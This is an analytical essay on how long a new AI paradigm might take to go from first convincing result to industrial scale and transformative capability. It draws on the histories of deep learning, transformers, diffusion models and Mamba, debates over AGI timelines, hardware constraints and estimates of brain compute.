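Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish master's student, described efficient backpropagation in 1970 without mentioning neural networks. Paul Werbos saw the connection in 1974 but did not publish it until 1981, probably because of an AI "winter" of low funding and interest, according to the thesis *Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning* (2018). David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method popular in 1986. For the first sixteen years, the main obstacle was that hardly anyone knew the method could be used to train neural networks.

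After 1986 researchers knew about backpropagation but could not get it to work on networks with many layers. Sepp Hochreiter explained why in 1991. The error signal shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control as it passes back through the layers. In 2010 the group of his supervisor, Jürgen Schmidhuber, ran plain backpropagation on graphics processors (GPUs), chips designed for video games, and cut the error rate on a standard test of handwritten digits to 0.35%. A well-known 2006 system with a new training method had reached only 1.2%, but that comparison slightly overstates the benefit of GPUs, because another group's network had reached 0.39% the same year. In *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), Schmidhuber lists the remedies that followed Hochreiter's finding but credits the 2010 results mainly to computing power. He also gives his own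 laboratory a large part in this history.

AlexNet also needed data, which came from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs released in 2009. The contest used more than a million of them. Without a test of that size, nobody could have seen how far ahead deep networks were.

Between AlexNet and GPT-2, the field gained software (Google's TensorFlow in 2015, PyTorch a year later), specialized chips, a great deal of money, and the transformer, on which GPT-2 depends. Those seven years therefore include the wait for another important idea. Someone who uses them to estimate build-out alone will overestimate B if the new approach needs no further major ideas, and may underestimate it if the approach needs two or three and they come more slowly.

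The transformer is the clearest case in which the time to reach industrial scale went into adding computing power. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) kept attention, a component that translation networks already used, and removed nearly everything around it. Older networks read a sentence one word at a time, but a transformer in training processes all the words at once, which suits GPUs well. Their larger model trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs and beat the previous best on English-to-German translation by more than two points on the usual 100-point scale.

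That training run took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. GPT-3, less than three years later, took about 3.1 × 10²³, roughly 14,000 times as many. Between the two, in 2018, Google trained the smaller version of BERT in four days on 16 of its own chips, according to *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019). The design changed little over this period. Most of the work went into larger machines, more text and the engineering that kept very large training runs from failing. ChatGPT came two and a half years after GPT-3, partly because OpenAI had to train its models to follow instructions. GPT-4 followed in March 2023, 5.8 years after the transformer paper.

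The 2015 paper on diffusion models contained the main idea, but for the next five years most image-generation researchers preferred generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network tries to fool another. In 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel simplified the training of diffusion models and used a better network, and the pictures became good enough to compete with those from GANs. Reaching industrial scale then took less than two years, because GPUs were plentiful and by 2022 researchers had collected billions of captioned images from the web. The first version of Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 GPU-hours, which a start-up could afford.

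Other people had done the slow part of the work behind AlphaFold long before. Biologists had been depositing protein structures in a public archive since 1971, and DeepMind could train on some 170,000 of them. The CASP contest had been scoring predictions every two years since 1994. AlphaFold 2 trained in about eleven days on 128 processor cores, which arguably falls short of industrial scale. A well-funded team spent most of the project's two years redesigning the system. The date of the first idea is also debatable, because biologists were already using correlated mutations in 1994 to guess which parts of a protein touch. Counted from then, a convincing result took 24 years.

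### State-space models, a build-out still under way

The state-space model is the most useful case for this question, since it is an attempt to replace the transformer and its outcome is still open. With each new piece of text *x*, it updates its running summary *h*:

hₜ = A·hₜ₋₁ + B·xₜ  yₜ = C·hₜ

Here *y* is the output, and *A*, *B* and *C* are learned quantities (this *B* is not the build-out time). The computation required grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the computation for a transformer's attention grows with the square of the length. The mathematics comes from Rudolf Kalman's 1960 work on control systems, and the modern versions date from 2020.

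Those versions did well on sound but poorly on text. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) traced the weakness to keeping *A*, *B* and *C* the same at every step, which prevents a model from remembering some words and ignoring others based on their content. Earlier designs had kept them fixed because this allowed a mathematical shortcut, without which training was too slow. Gu and Dao let *B*, *C* and the step size depend on the input, gave up the shortcut, and recovered the speed with an algorithm that keeps the summary in the fastest part of a GPU's memory. Their model with about three billion parameters outperformed transformers of the same size and matched some twice as large. A specific technical obstacle thus accounted for the three years from 2020, and two people who understood both the mathematics and the hardware removed it.

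Companies took up the design quickly but kept some attention layers. AI21 Labs released Jamba, a hybrid of Mamba and transformer layers, within four months, and a version with almost 400 billion parameters in August 2024. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a hybrid with 30 billion parameters, and its *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one with 550 billion, trained on 20 trillion tokens. Ultra generates text 1.6 to 5.9 times as fast as three open competitors with similar accuracy, but it is not in the top tier for performance, according to *Nvidia’s Nemotron Goes Big*.

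Pure Mamba models have not grown in the same way. The two in *Beyond State Capacity* (October 2026), a study of why such models fail to retrieve information from earlier in a text, have 7.3 and 8 billion parameters and date from 2024. Mamba compresses the text into a fixed-size summary, which must discard something, whereas attention keeps the whole text available. So Mamba, a proposed successor to the transformer, has reached industrial scale as a component that makes transformers more efficient. Depending on what one counts as success, Mamba took eight months or two and a half years to succeed, or has not yet done so.

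### Where to start counting

Deep networks make the starting-point problem obvious. All the intervals below end with GPT-2 in February 2019.

| Starting point | Years to GPT-2 |
|---|---|
| 1965: first networks with many layers | 54 |
| 1970: efficient backpropagation | 49 |
| 1986: backpropagation becomes popular | 33 |
| 1989: backpropagation trains image networks of the modern kind | 30 |
| 2006: revival of interest in deep networks | 13 |
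| 2009: deep networks win their first official contests | 10 |
| 2012: AlexNet | 6.3 |
| 2017: the transformer | 1.7 |

The first date comes from Schmidhuber's longer survey, *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014). Every entry is defensible, so a person can argue that new approaches are slow by choosing 1970 or that they are fast by choosing 2012.

The right starting point depends on what the forecaster assumes. The nearest historical equivalent of Quinn's instantly convincing paper is AlexNet, not Linnainmaa's thesis, so the fair comparison is the interval of six or seven years. If the forecaster assumes only that somebody has written down the key idea, the comparison should start in 1970 or 1986, and the wait is several decades.

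The sum D + B + G has no separate term for the years between an idea and its first convincing result. This matters little when D comes from Alexander's method, because he dates the transformer to 2017 and deep learning to 2010, when they began to succeed. His intervals run from one success to the next, so they already include those years. But a forecaster who believes the key idea is already in print cannot set D to zero for that reason, because diffusion models were in print for five years, and backpropagation for 42, before they convinced many people outside a small group.

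The size that counts as industrial scale also increases over time. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, about half as many as the model with which Gu and Dao first showed that Mamba worked on text. Mamba was therefore at industrial scale by the standards of 2019 on the day it appeared, but by the standards of 2026 it needed to become a couple of hundred times larger. A new approach has to catch up with a competitor that is still growing, so intervals from different decades are not directly comparable.

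### The approaches that are missing

Everything in the table succeeded, or has at least partly succeeded. A list of methods that people once found equally promising would look different.

In 1982 the Japanese government launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build intelligent computers around logic programming, in which a machine derives conclusions from stated facts and rules. The project had money, talent and worldwide attention, and rival governments started programmes in response. It produced working machines, but no industry grew out of them. Such resources can help a workable approach reach industrial scale sooner, but they were not enough to make this one succeed.

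The training method that Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov introduced in 2006 is a less obvious case. They trained a network first on unlabelled data, one layer at a time, and then adjusted it with labelled examples. This did a lot to revive interest in deep networks, but Schmidhuber points out that most of the systems that won contests from 2009 onwards used ordinary backpropagation with labelled data. Observers in 2007 would have correctly predicted that deep networks had a future but misidentified the method that would be used to train them.

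Capsule networks are the most instructive example, because they came from the same company as the transformer in the same year. In October 2017, Hinton and two colleagues at Google published a design that groups artificial neurons so that each group can represent an object's position and orientation. It matched the best results on recognizing handwritten digits. Nine years later, nobody has built an industrial-scale system from it. Someone who read both papers at the end of 2017 might not have known which one would matter.

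One way to reduce the bias is to fix the list of candidates before the outcome is known. Gu and Dao provided such a list in December 2023, when they discussed five rivals to Mamba: linear attention, H3, Hyena, RetNet and RWKV. The title of the RetNet paper called it a successor to the transformer. Almost three years later, two of the six, Mamba and forms of linear attention, have reached industrial scale inside hybrids. None of the other four has become the basis of a leading language model. All six had already outlasted many other proposals by the time Gu and Dao discussed them.

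Let *s* be the share of promising approaches that ever mature, and F(t) the share of those that do so within *t* years of their first convincing result. Then

P(a promising approach matures within t years) = s × F(t)

The table gives information only about F. If *s* is a third and F(3) is 80%, a new approach that looks promising today has about a 27% chance of reaching industrial scale within three years.

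But the question in this debate is usually conditional. Quinn and the respondents asked how long a non-prosaic approach would take *if* it were the one that led to transformative AI, which sets *s* to 1. The dead ends should therefore not count against the speed of an approach that is assumed to work.

Even then, another bias remains, because the table omits slow successes as well as failures. A table drawn up in 2005 would not have included deep networks, which had looked promising in 1989 but were not proven until 2012. Likewise, a table drawn up in 2026 cannot include an approach that first looked promising in 2015 and will mature in 2040. The recent rows were bound to show short times, since no method first published in 2014 or later could have taken more than twelve years. F is therefore slower than the table suggests, though nobody can calculate by how much from the successes alone.

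### Seven years from obscurity to AGI

*AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (Bouchard, 2025), an October 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes an argument about these precedents. It puts the chance of AGI within seven years at significantly less than 0.1%. Most of the post is about the weaknesses of LLMs, but near the end it considers other routes. Bouchard accepted that something better than LLMs would eventually come, but argued that even if someone discovered it soon, it was extremely unlikely to get from conception to a working AGI in seven years.

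Steven Byrnes, who agrees that LLMs will not become AGI, objected to that last step. He asked readers to imagine hearing a prediction in 2018 about an approach that consisted of a paper or two and that almost nobody took seriously. The prediction was that within seven years, companies would invest hundreds of billions of dollars in the approach and researchers would write 40,000 papers about it. Systems using it would pass doctoral examinations and solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems, when AI in 2018 could not yet pass a science test for 13-year-olds. Byrnes wrote that anyone would have called this extremely unlikely, and that it happened. He also thought a future approach could move faster, since it would start with resources that did not exist in 2018.

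The example is a good one, but Byrnes made the starting point look more obscure than it was. His seven years began after the first convincing result. By 2018, attention was four years old, the transformer was a year old and already held records in translation, and Google and OpenAI were both training transformer language models.

Bouchard replied that the comparison fails whether or not LLMs are a path to AGI. If they are not, their progress shows that a lot can happen in seven years, which nobody had denied, but not that seven years is enough to reach AGI. If they are, seven years was not enough, because AGI had not arrived by 2025. Most people who expected LLMs to lead to AGI thought it would take another two to seven years, or nine to fourteen in total.

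Byrnes answered that he had never claimed to prove that seven years would suffice, and asked for a reason to believe they almost certainly would not. Some things in AI take less than seven years and others take more, so he proposed starting from roughly even odds. He added that he would not have replied if the post had implied a chance below 20% rather than below 0.1%. Bouchard acknowledged that the claim rested on an intuition from watching the field, and declined to put a number on it.

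Bouchard did offer other precedents. About four decades passed between backpropagation and AlexNet, and 73 years between the first mathematical model of a neuron, in 1943, and DeepMind's victory at Go. LeCun published his plan for human-level AI in 2022 and said two years later that it would take at least another decade and probably much more, which makes at least twelve years in total by his own estimate. Bouchard also thought that unusual ideas struggle to attract money, so someone who had already written the crucial paper might now be working on something else.

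These examples showed that Byrnes and Bouchard were counting from different starting points. Bouchard counted from an approach's conception. Byrnes counted from the last obscure paper, after which the approach is too impressive to ignore. He agreed that the path from the first obscure paper to superintelligence takes much longer than seven years, and suggested that the right idea might already have been in development for a decade or more. On the figures for deep networks, the two starting points are 42 years apart, so each of them could be right about the interval they had in mind.

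In every row of the table, including the one for deep networks as a whole, the step from a convincing result to industrial scale took less than seven years. The table is missing slow cases, so it can't establish a rule, but the history is enough to show that a short build-out is not "extremely unlikely".

A new approach can prove useful at a small fraction of its eventual size. AlexNet was trained on two GPUs and the first transformer on eight. Bouchard argued that if AGI needs as much computation as some estimates give for the brain, roughly that of the world's largest supercomputers, most researchers could not afford to test new ideas for it. But they can test ideas on a small scale first, and companies with large computers can then scale up the ones that work.

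Bouchard and Byrnes were arguing about how long an approach needs to reach AGI, and these cases cannot settle that because none of them has reached it. Unless today's LLMs already count as transformative, we know only that AGI had not arrived by October 2026, fourteen years after AlexNet and a little over nine after the transformer. This slightly favours Bouchard, because the best-documented approach has already taken more than seven years. Byrnes can reasonably answer that a method he considers a dead end is no guide to the speed of one that works. But then he can't use LLMs as evidence that an approach will reach AGI in seven years either, only that much can change in that time.

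The cases also don't support either number in the thread. A handful of examples can't justify a probability below 0.1%, and giving even odds is a way of expressing ignorance. Bouchard was not persuaded, and three weeks later, in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, he again put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 well below 0.1%. That figure covers every route to AGI, so it requires near certainty about how long it takes to get from the right idea to AGI, about how long ago someone conceived that idea, or about both.

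## What a new approach would inherit and what it would have to build

A new approach found today would have far more to build on than neural networks did in 2012 or the transformer did in 2017. Scott Alexander thinks this removes most of the build-out time. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* he notes that it took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, and says most of that time went into scaling up, which the industry has now done. He says that if someone invents a new approach in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly supply enough computing power to train models the size of a human brain. Steven Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*. He expects that if researchers had a full specification of an algorithm capable of AGI, writing fast code for it, fixing the faults and running the training would add "only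 a couple years".

Both estimates assume that what the industry has built for LLMs would be useful to a different learning algorithm, but some of it would be more useful than the rest.

### Money, buildings, people and data

Capital is the easiest resource to redirect. The research institute Epoch AI puts the industry's capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year. Most of this pays for equipment that LLM customers are waiting to use, but a serious trial of another approach would need only a small part of it. OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development was about $9 billion for 2025, according to Epoch AI. One per cent of that, about $90 million, is nearly a fifth of the $490 million that Epoch AI estimates it cost to train xAI's 2025 model Grok 4. The billion dollars that Yann LeCun raised for AMI would pay for two training runs of that size.

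But LeCun was already famous, and an unknown researcher with an odd idea can't raise a billion dollars. Alexander's own account of the leading companies also counts against his claim. If they won't risk money on other approaches while LLMs keep improving, the firms with the most computing power are the least likely to commit it to a new one. TechCentral's *OpenAI and Broadcom build a chip to rival Nvidia's Blackwell* also describes OpenAI and Anthropic as struggling to get enough computing power for their existing products. A convincing result would probably change the companies' minds, so their reluctance mostly delays that result.

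A new approach would inherit existing data centres almost unchanged. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and the power and cooling systems that support training on that scale work equally well for any algorithm. The network connecting the chips might need changes if the new method moved data between them in a different pattern, but that would take much less work than building a new site.

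Some of researchers' skills would transfer to a new approach. People who know how to divide a computation among thousands of machines, or how to keep a long training run going when some of the machines fail, could do the same for another algorithm. Their knowledge of which settings work would transfer much less well. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) describes how sensitive training is to these settings, even for transformers. Researchers long believed that the simplest form of gradient descent was inherently worse for training transformers than Adam, the usual variant. Recent work has found very little difference between them when the settings are right.

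An efficient way to scale up transformers also took years to find. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most of any extra computing power on a bigger network and little on more text. In 2022, a DeepMind team showed that the two should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this correction cut the computing needed at 2023 scale by a factor of 3.7, and they think another architecture might require a similar effort. But an inefficient method wastes computing power without preventing progress. GPT-3 came out two years before the correction and was still a great advance.

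How much of today's training data a new system could reuse depends on what it learns from. Any method that learns from text or video can use the same datasets as today's models. If a system learned mainly by acting, as a child does, developers would have to build many environments for it to act in. Existing AI could still supply some of the parts. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI might need a built-in tendency to attend to human speech early in its training. This requires only a program that can tell whether a sound is speech, which he calls trivial with today's tools.

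How much existing software a new approach could inherit also depends on whether it uses gradient descent. PyTorch and similar packages are convenient mainly because they automatically work out how each weight in a network affects the error. JEPA or a successor to the transformer would use this feature constantly, but a method without gradient descent would not need it. Such a method could still use the underlying programs that schedule jobs, move data and recover from failures.

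### The hardware lottery

Chips are the most doubtful part of the inheritance. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that a research idea often wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is deep learning. Neural networks consist mostly of matrix multiplications, which are large numbers of simple sums that a machine can do simultaneously. The ordinary processors of the 1980s and 1990s suited them very badly because they carried out instructions one after another and fetched data through a single narrow channel. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats. A year later another group did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

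In the 1980s, designers built special machines for AI, but mostly for logic programming, as in Japan's Fifth Generation project. The favoured programming languages, LISP and Prolog, also suited logic. Researchers who wanted to train neural networks mostly had to write their own low-level code until better tools appeared, beginning with Matlab's neural-network package in the early 1990s. Researchers therefore spent some of the 42 years between backpropagation and AlexNet waiting for suitable machines.

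Hooker thinks the problem may now be worse, because chip designers have specialized in the operations that today's networks use. She cites a 2019 paper by Paul Barham and Michael Isard about capsule networks, which ran reasonably well on ordinary processors, but their speed dropped sharply on GPUs and Google's own AI chips. Capsule networks may have been a poor idea, but their failure is weaker evidence of that than it looks, because few people could afford to test them at a large size.

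*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) makes the same argument about diffusion models that generate text, warning that chips optimized for transformers will lead the field to neglect them. This is not a very good example, because most text-diffusion models contain a transformer and run well on GPUs. Methods that depart further from deep learning are most at risk. Hooker points out that the brain learns through local changes at each connection, not through an update computed for the whole network at once, and that it doesn't use all of itself for every input. GPUs are poorly suited to algorithms that leave most of the chip idle.

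If existing chips don't suit the new approach, designing new ones usually costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years, according to Hooker. She adds that a specialized chip pays for itself only if it is used for more than three years, which discourages companies from designing one for an unproven method. Hardware made from new materials takes 10 to 20 years to develop.

A recent case suggests that the design stage, at least, can be shorter. In June 2026 OpenAI presented Jalapeño, a chip for running LLMs that it had designed with the chip company Broadcom, and said that its own models had helped it finish the design in nine months. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives two to three years as normal for this stage. But according to Tom's Hardware, the two companies had already worked together for more than 18 months by October 2025, and OpenAI planned to start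 using the chip at the end of 2026. The first deployment would therefore come more than two and a half years after the partnership began, with full deployment due only by the end of 2029. The next version is reportedly due in 2028. OpenAI also knew exactly what the chip was for, while the designers of a chip for a new approach would be designing it for an algorithm that was still changing.

A custom chip would therefore take up all of a two-year window and perhaps a third of an eight-year one. But a new approach might not need one. AlexNet and GPT-3 both ran on GPUs, and a company can scale up on inefficient chips while it waits for better ones. How much inefficiency the company could tolerate depends on how much computing the approach requires.

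### A brain's lifetime of computing

The human brain gives a rough idea of how much computation a much better learning algorithm might need. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, and a person takes 10⁹ seconds (about 32 years) to become an expert, then becoming an expert takes 10²⁴ operations.

Companies have already used far more computing than this to train a model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, though it labels the estimate as imprecise. Its estimate for Grok 4, which it lists as the largest training run of known size, is about 5 × 10²⁶. If a human lifetime takes 10²⁴ operations, GPT-4 took as much computing as 20 lifetimes and Grok 4 as much as 500. A run of 10²⁴ operations is a tenth of the size at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk.

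A modern chip such as Nvidia's H100 can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. A cluster of 100,000 of them would get through 10²⁴ operations in

10²⁴ / (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 25,000 seconds

or about seven hours. Ten chips would need about eight years. At $2 an hour for each chip, close to the rate Epoch AI used for Grok 4, either option costs about $1.4 million.

The brain figure is very uncertain. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than thirty experts and compared several methods. One method adds up the operations needed to imitate the brain's mechanisms in enough detail. Another scales up from a part of the brain whose work machines can already approximate, and a third derives an upper bound from the brain's energy use. Carlsmith finds estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible and thinks it more likely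 than not that 10¹⁵ is enough. He gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed.

| Brain's operations per second | Operations in 10⁹ seconds | Time on 100,000 chips | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 4 minutes | $14,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 7 hours | $1.4 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 29 days | $140 million |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 790 years | $1.4 trillion |

A large company could afford any amount of computing in Carlsmith's plausible range. Byrnes believes that brain-like AGI would need less computing than the central figure here. At 10¹⁹ operations a second, which Carlsmith does not rule out, a single lifetime would take twenty times as much computing as training Grok 4 did, and Alexander's claim that the industry has already scaled up would be false.

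The calculation also assumes that the new algorithm learns as efficiently as a person does. Carlsmith estimated the compute needed to *run* a system with the brain's abilities, given the right software, and warned that training usually takes far more. One image-recognition network he mentions needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture, but took about 10¹⁹ to train. If a new algorithm needed a thousand lifetimes of experience, the total would be 10²⁷ operations, or twice the training compute of Grok 4. The total would be the same if it learned from one lifetime but its developers had to try a thousand versions first. They would have to experiment because they wouldn't have the initial settings that the brain got from evolution.

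Memory could be a tighter limit than arithmetic. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich in which the strengths of all the connections would have filled 10,000 terabytes. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's wiring at every step. Holding that much data would take the built-in memory of about 125,000 H100s. A practical algorithm could probably use far less memory than a detailed simulation, but nobody knows how much less.

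Another reason not to take the seven hours literally is that learning by acting is harder to do in parallel than learning from text. An LLM's training text already exists, so thousands of chips can read different parts of it simultaneously. A system that learns by acting has to see the result of one action before it chooses the next, and each new skill may depend on earlier ones. To fit 32 years of such experience into seven hours, it would have to run 40,000 times faster than a person. Neurons signal to one another on a scale of milliseconds, so if the algorithm had to complete one round of signals before starting the next, each round would have to take about 25 billionths of a second. Light travels only 7.5 metres in that time, much less than the length of a data centre.

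Running many copies at once helps only if the algorithm can merge what they learn. Otherwise, 40,000 copies running for seven hours would have only seven hours of experience each. A single copy running at a hundred times human speed would need about four months to gain 32 years of experience. At ten times human speed, it would need more than three years, which is longer than the shortest window. Practice with physical robots happens in real time, though a developer can use many robots or replace some of the practice with simulation.

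By the same arithmetic, the hardware lottery is mainly a problem for the small group that must produce the first convincing result. Suppose a new algorithm fits GPUs so poorly that it can use only 1% of their normal training speed. A brain's lifetime of computing would then take 29 days instead of seven hours on 100,000 chips, which a large company could easily accept, but about 800 years instead of eight on ten chips. Once a convincing result exists, a rich company can make up for a good deal of inefficiency by using more chips. The lottery would therefore add more time to the obscure years before a breakthrough than to the build-out after it.

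### Why a better method can look worse in a small test

A small group could also fail to recognize a good method even when testing it on suitable hardware. Gundlach and colleagues studied this possibility while trying to explain an earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues found that better algorithms had cut the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

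Gundlach and colleagues first changed the components of a small transformer, such as how it tracks word order, one at a time. Most of the changes made less than a twofold difference. Combined with the replacement of the older design, they yielded a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold product of the separate gains. At this size, the gain was far below 22,000-fold.

To test whether the gains grow with scale, they then trained three kinds of model at sizes from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The three were a modern transformer, a "retro" transformer without four of the improvements made since 2017, and an LSTM, the kind of network that led the field before transformers. For each kind, they tuned the learning rate and fitted a curve to the best results at each amount of computing.

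The curves have a simple form. Once an unavoidable minimum is subtracted, a model's prediction error falls as C^(−α), where *C* is the computing used in training and α measures how quickly extra computing helps. If the new method has a higher α than the old one, its advantage is

f(C) = k × C^(1 − α_old/α_new)

where *f* is the number of times more computing the old method needs for the same result, *C* is the amount the old method uses, and *k* is a constant. If the two values of α are equal, *f* is the same at every scale. If the new method's α is higher, *f* keeps growing. Gundlach and colleagues call an advance of this kind scale-dependent.

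The modern and retro transformers had almost the same α, so the improvements since 2017 helped about equally at every size. The LSTM's α was clearly lower. It needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a fairly poor level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating the curves to the largest models of 2017 gives a factor of about 77. In the first version of their paper, Ho and colleagues had estimated the transformer's advantage at 7.2, with a range from 3.3 to 45.7. A single figure like this is misleading if the true advantage depends on scale.

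At the scale of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues can account for a 3,360-fold total gain. Replacing LSTMs with transformers contributed a factor of 352, and correcting the recipe for scaling contributed a factor of 3.7. These two scale-dependent advances make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, where gains add instead of multiplying. An earlier version of the work, summarized by MIT FutureTech, put their share at 91% for a period ending in 2025.

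These figures are extrapolated from very small models to a training run of about 10²² operations. A slightly different α for the LSTM would change the factor of 352 considerably, and the researchers say that better settings might have made their LSTMs scale better. Few people have tried to scale up LSTMs, while thousands have worked on transformers. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and the missing factor might come from better data or from many small improvements they did not test. The main finding is more secure than the numbers because the gap between the two designs grew within the range they measured.

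A method with a higher α can therefore be less efficient than its rival in small tests and more efficient in large ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites figures from the earlier version that put the transformer's advantage at 6 for 10¹⁵ operations and 28 for 10¹⁷, which is about a tenfold increase for every thousandfold increase in computing. Suppose that a new method's advantage over the transformer grows at the same rate, but that at 10¹⁷ operations it needs twice as much computing as a transformer. A researcher who tested it at that size would reject it, though it would be five times as efficient as a transformer at 10²⁰ operations and five hundred times as efficient at 10²⁶.

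Large-scale computing was once so expensive that a method like this could have stayed hidden for many years. But 10²⁰ operations now cost about $140 on rented chips, and 10²³ cost about $140,000. This is why Forethought argues that growth in computing makes scale-dependent advances easier to notice. If nobody had invented the transformer, even a badly made one would stand out today, because it might still be a hundred times better than an LSTM, if not a thousand. This supports Alexander's view that the wait for a new idea will be shorter than before. The effect is weaker for a radical departure, which may not predict text at all. Researchers then can't compare its error with an LLM's, and have to wait until it does something useful.

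If Gundlach and colleagues are right, most of the measured improvement in efficiency since 2012 came from one change of architecture, whose benefits grew as companies bought more chips. The smooth trend would then not be evidence that good ideas arrive steadily, or that another idea of that size is on its way.

### Whether a developer ecosystem has to form first

Quinn expected a non-prosaic approach to be slow partly because developers would have to build shared tools, and a new programming language can take more than ten years to become widely used. Rust, for example, had its first stable release in 2015, but Linux developers did not accept it for use in the operating system's core until the end of 2022. PyTorch spread much faster. By 2019, about three years after its first release, most papers that named their software at several leading conferences used it. A research group can choose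 new tools for its next project, whereas Linux consists of millions of lines of old code that people depend on. PyTorch is the better comparison because a new learning algorithm would have few users at first and no old code.

The ecosystem also probably doesn't have to come first. To train GPT-3, OpenAI needed tools that its own staff could use. Most of the packages for building products on LLMs appeared after the models were good enough to make such products worthwhile. The lone company that Quinn allowed as an exception would also need tools that its own staff could use, and it could adopt its own system as soon as the system worked. HotHardware reports that the most active users of AI agents inside OpenAI run more than 60 hours of agent work a day by running many agents at once. They aren't typical employees, but they show how easily a developer can adopt its own tools.

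Quinn's argument is stronger for a market of many competing AI services. Even there, a new approach could use much of what exists. A business that uses an AI service doesn't need to know which algorithm produces the answers. When developers replaced most of the attention layers in some language models with Mamba layers, customers could keep using the same interfaces. Customers would need new tools only if the new system behaved so differently that text input and output no longer suited it.

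Other firms, however, take a long time to change how they work. The economist Paul David found that in 1899, nearly two decades after the first commercial power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took about another twenty years to reach half. The motors worked, but factory owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods to get much benefit from them. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed American adults of working age in August 2024, some 21 months after ChatGPT appeared. They found that almost 40% had used generative AI, but estimated that it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours.

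Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, use this kind of evidence in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) to argue that inventing a method, developing useful applications and adopting them each have their own speed limit. Adoption depends on how fast people, organizations and laws can change, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did.

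If this is right, slow adoption mainly delays the *effects* of a new approach and by itself adds nothing to B or G. But Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that developers often need experience from real use to make a system capable. Self-driving cars improved slowly because each stage of testing had to be safe before the next could begin. Where developers need that kind of experience, slow adoption also delays capability.

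How much this matters depends on the work. A company can test a system's mathematics or programming inside its own data centre, as often as it likes. Finding out whether a system is good at medicine or management takes longer, because patients take months to recover and businesses take years to grow. No amount of inherited computing power could much speed up Byrnes's own test for AGI, which is founding and growing a very large company.

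## From the first useful system to transformative capability

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that once a new approach is doing anything that looks impressive and relevant to AGI, another 0 to 30 person-years of research will turn it into superintelligence. He expects this to take between zero and two years. Superintelligence is a higher bar than transformative capability, so if he is right, the capability gap G is at most two years. LLMs have already taken longer than that. They have been plainly useful since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and almost four years later people still disagree about whether they will ever become transformative.

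### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes thinks the cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm, and he expects brain-like AGI to learn new jobs as people do, without separate development work for each one. A person can learn to steer an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, without a research project. Economists who see AI as a normal technology expect people to do a lot of development work to fit it to each new job, while many who expect AGI from LLMs think AI systems will do that work. For example, a developer who wanted an LLM to run a restaurant might collect emails from successful restaurant owners or build a simulated restaurant to train it in. Human owners don't learn the business that way, and Byrnes doesn't expect brain-like AGI to need to either.

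He attributes the power of LLMs almost entirely to imitation. An LLM learns to write what people often write in a given context. This quickly gives it impressive abilities, but it is unclear how to take it far beyond what people already know. A person who hears a baffling remark, by contrast, asks what it means instead of starting to repeat it in similar situations. Children can even develop a language without examples to imitate. Deaf children in Nicaragua invented a sign language with its own grammar, whereas an LLM trained on text with no grammar would not invent one.

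A brain-like system would therefore have to develop human-level understanding itself, including the ability to use language and do useful intellectual work. Byrnes cannot think of an obstacle that would let a system get that far but keep it from reaching superintelligence. He draws a comparison with AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it far better than any human takes very little more. Developers could also give a working AGI more artificial neurons, run it faster, make it more curious than people are, or copy it and merge what the copies learn.

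Byrnes argues that anyone who expects slower progress has to name an obstacle that would let the approach do impressive things yet keep it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. He cannot think of one. If researchers got stuck on a detail, they could look it up in some 100,000 papers on how the brain works, which would be much easier to use once someone understood the outline.

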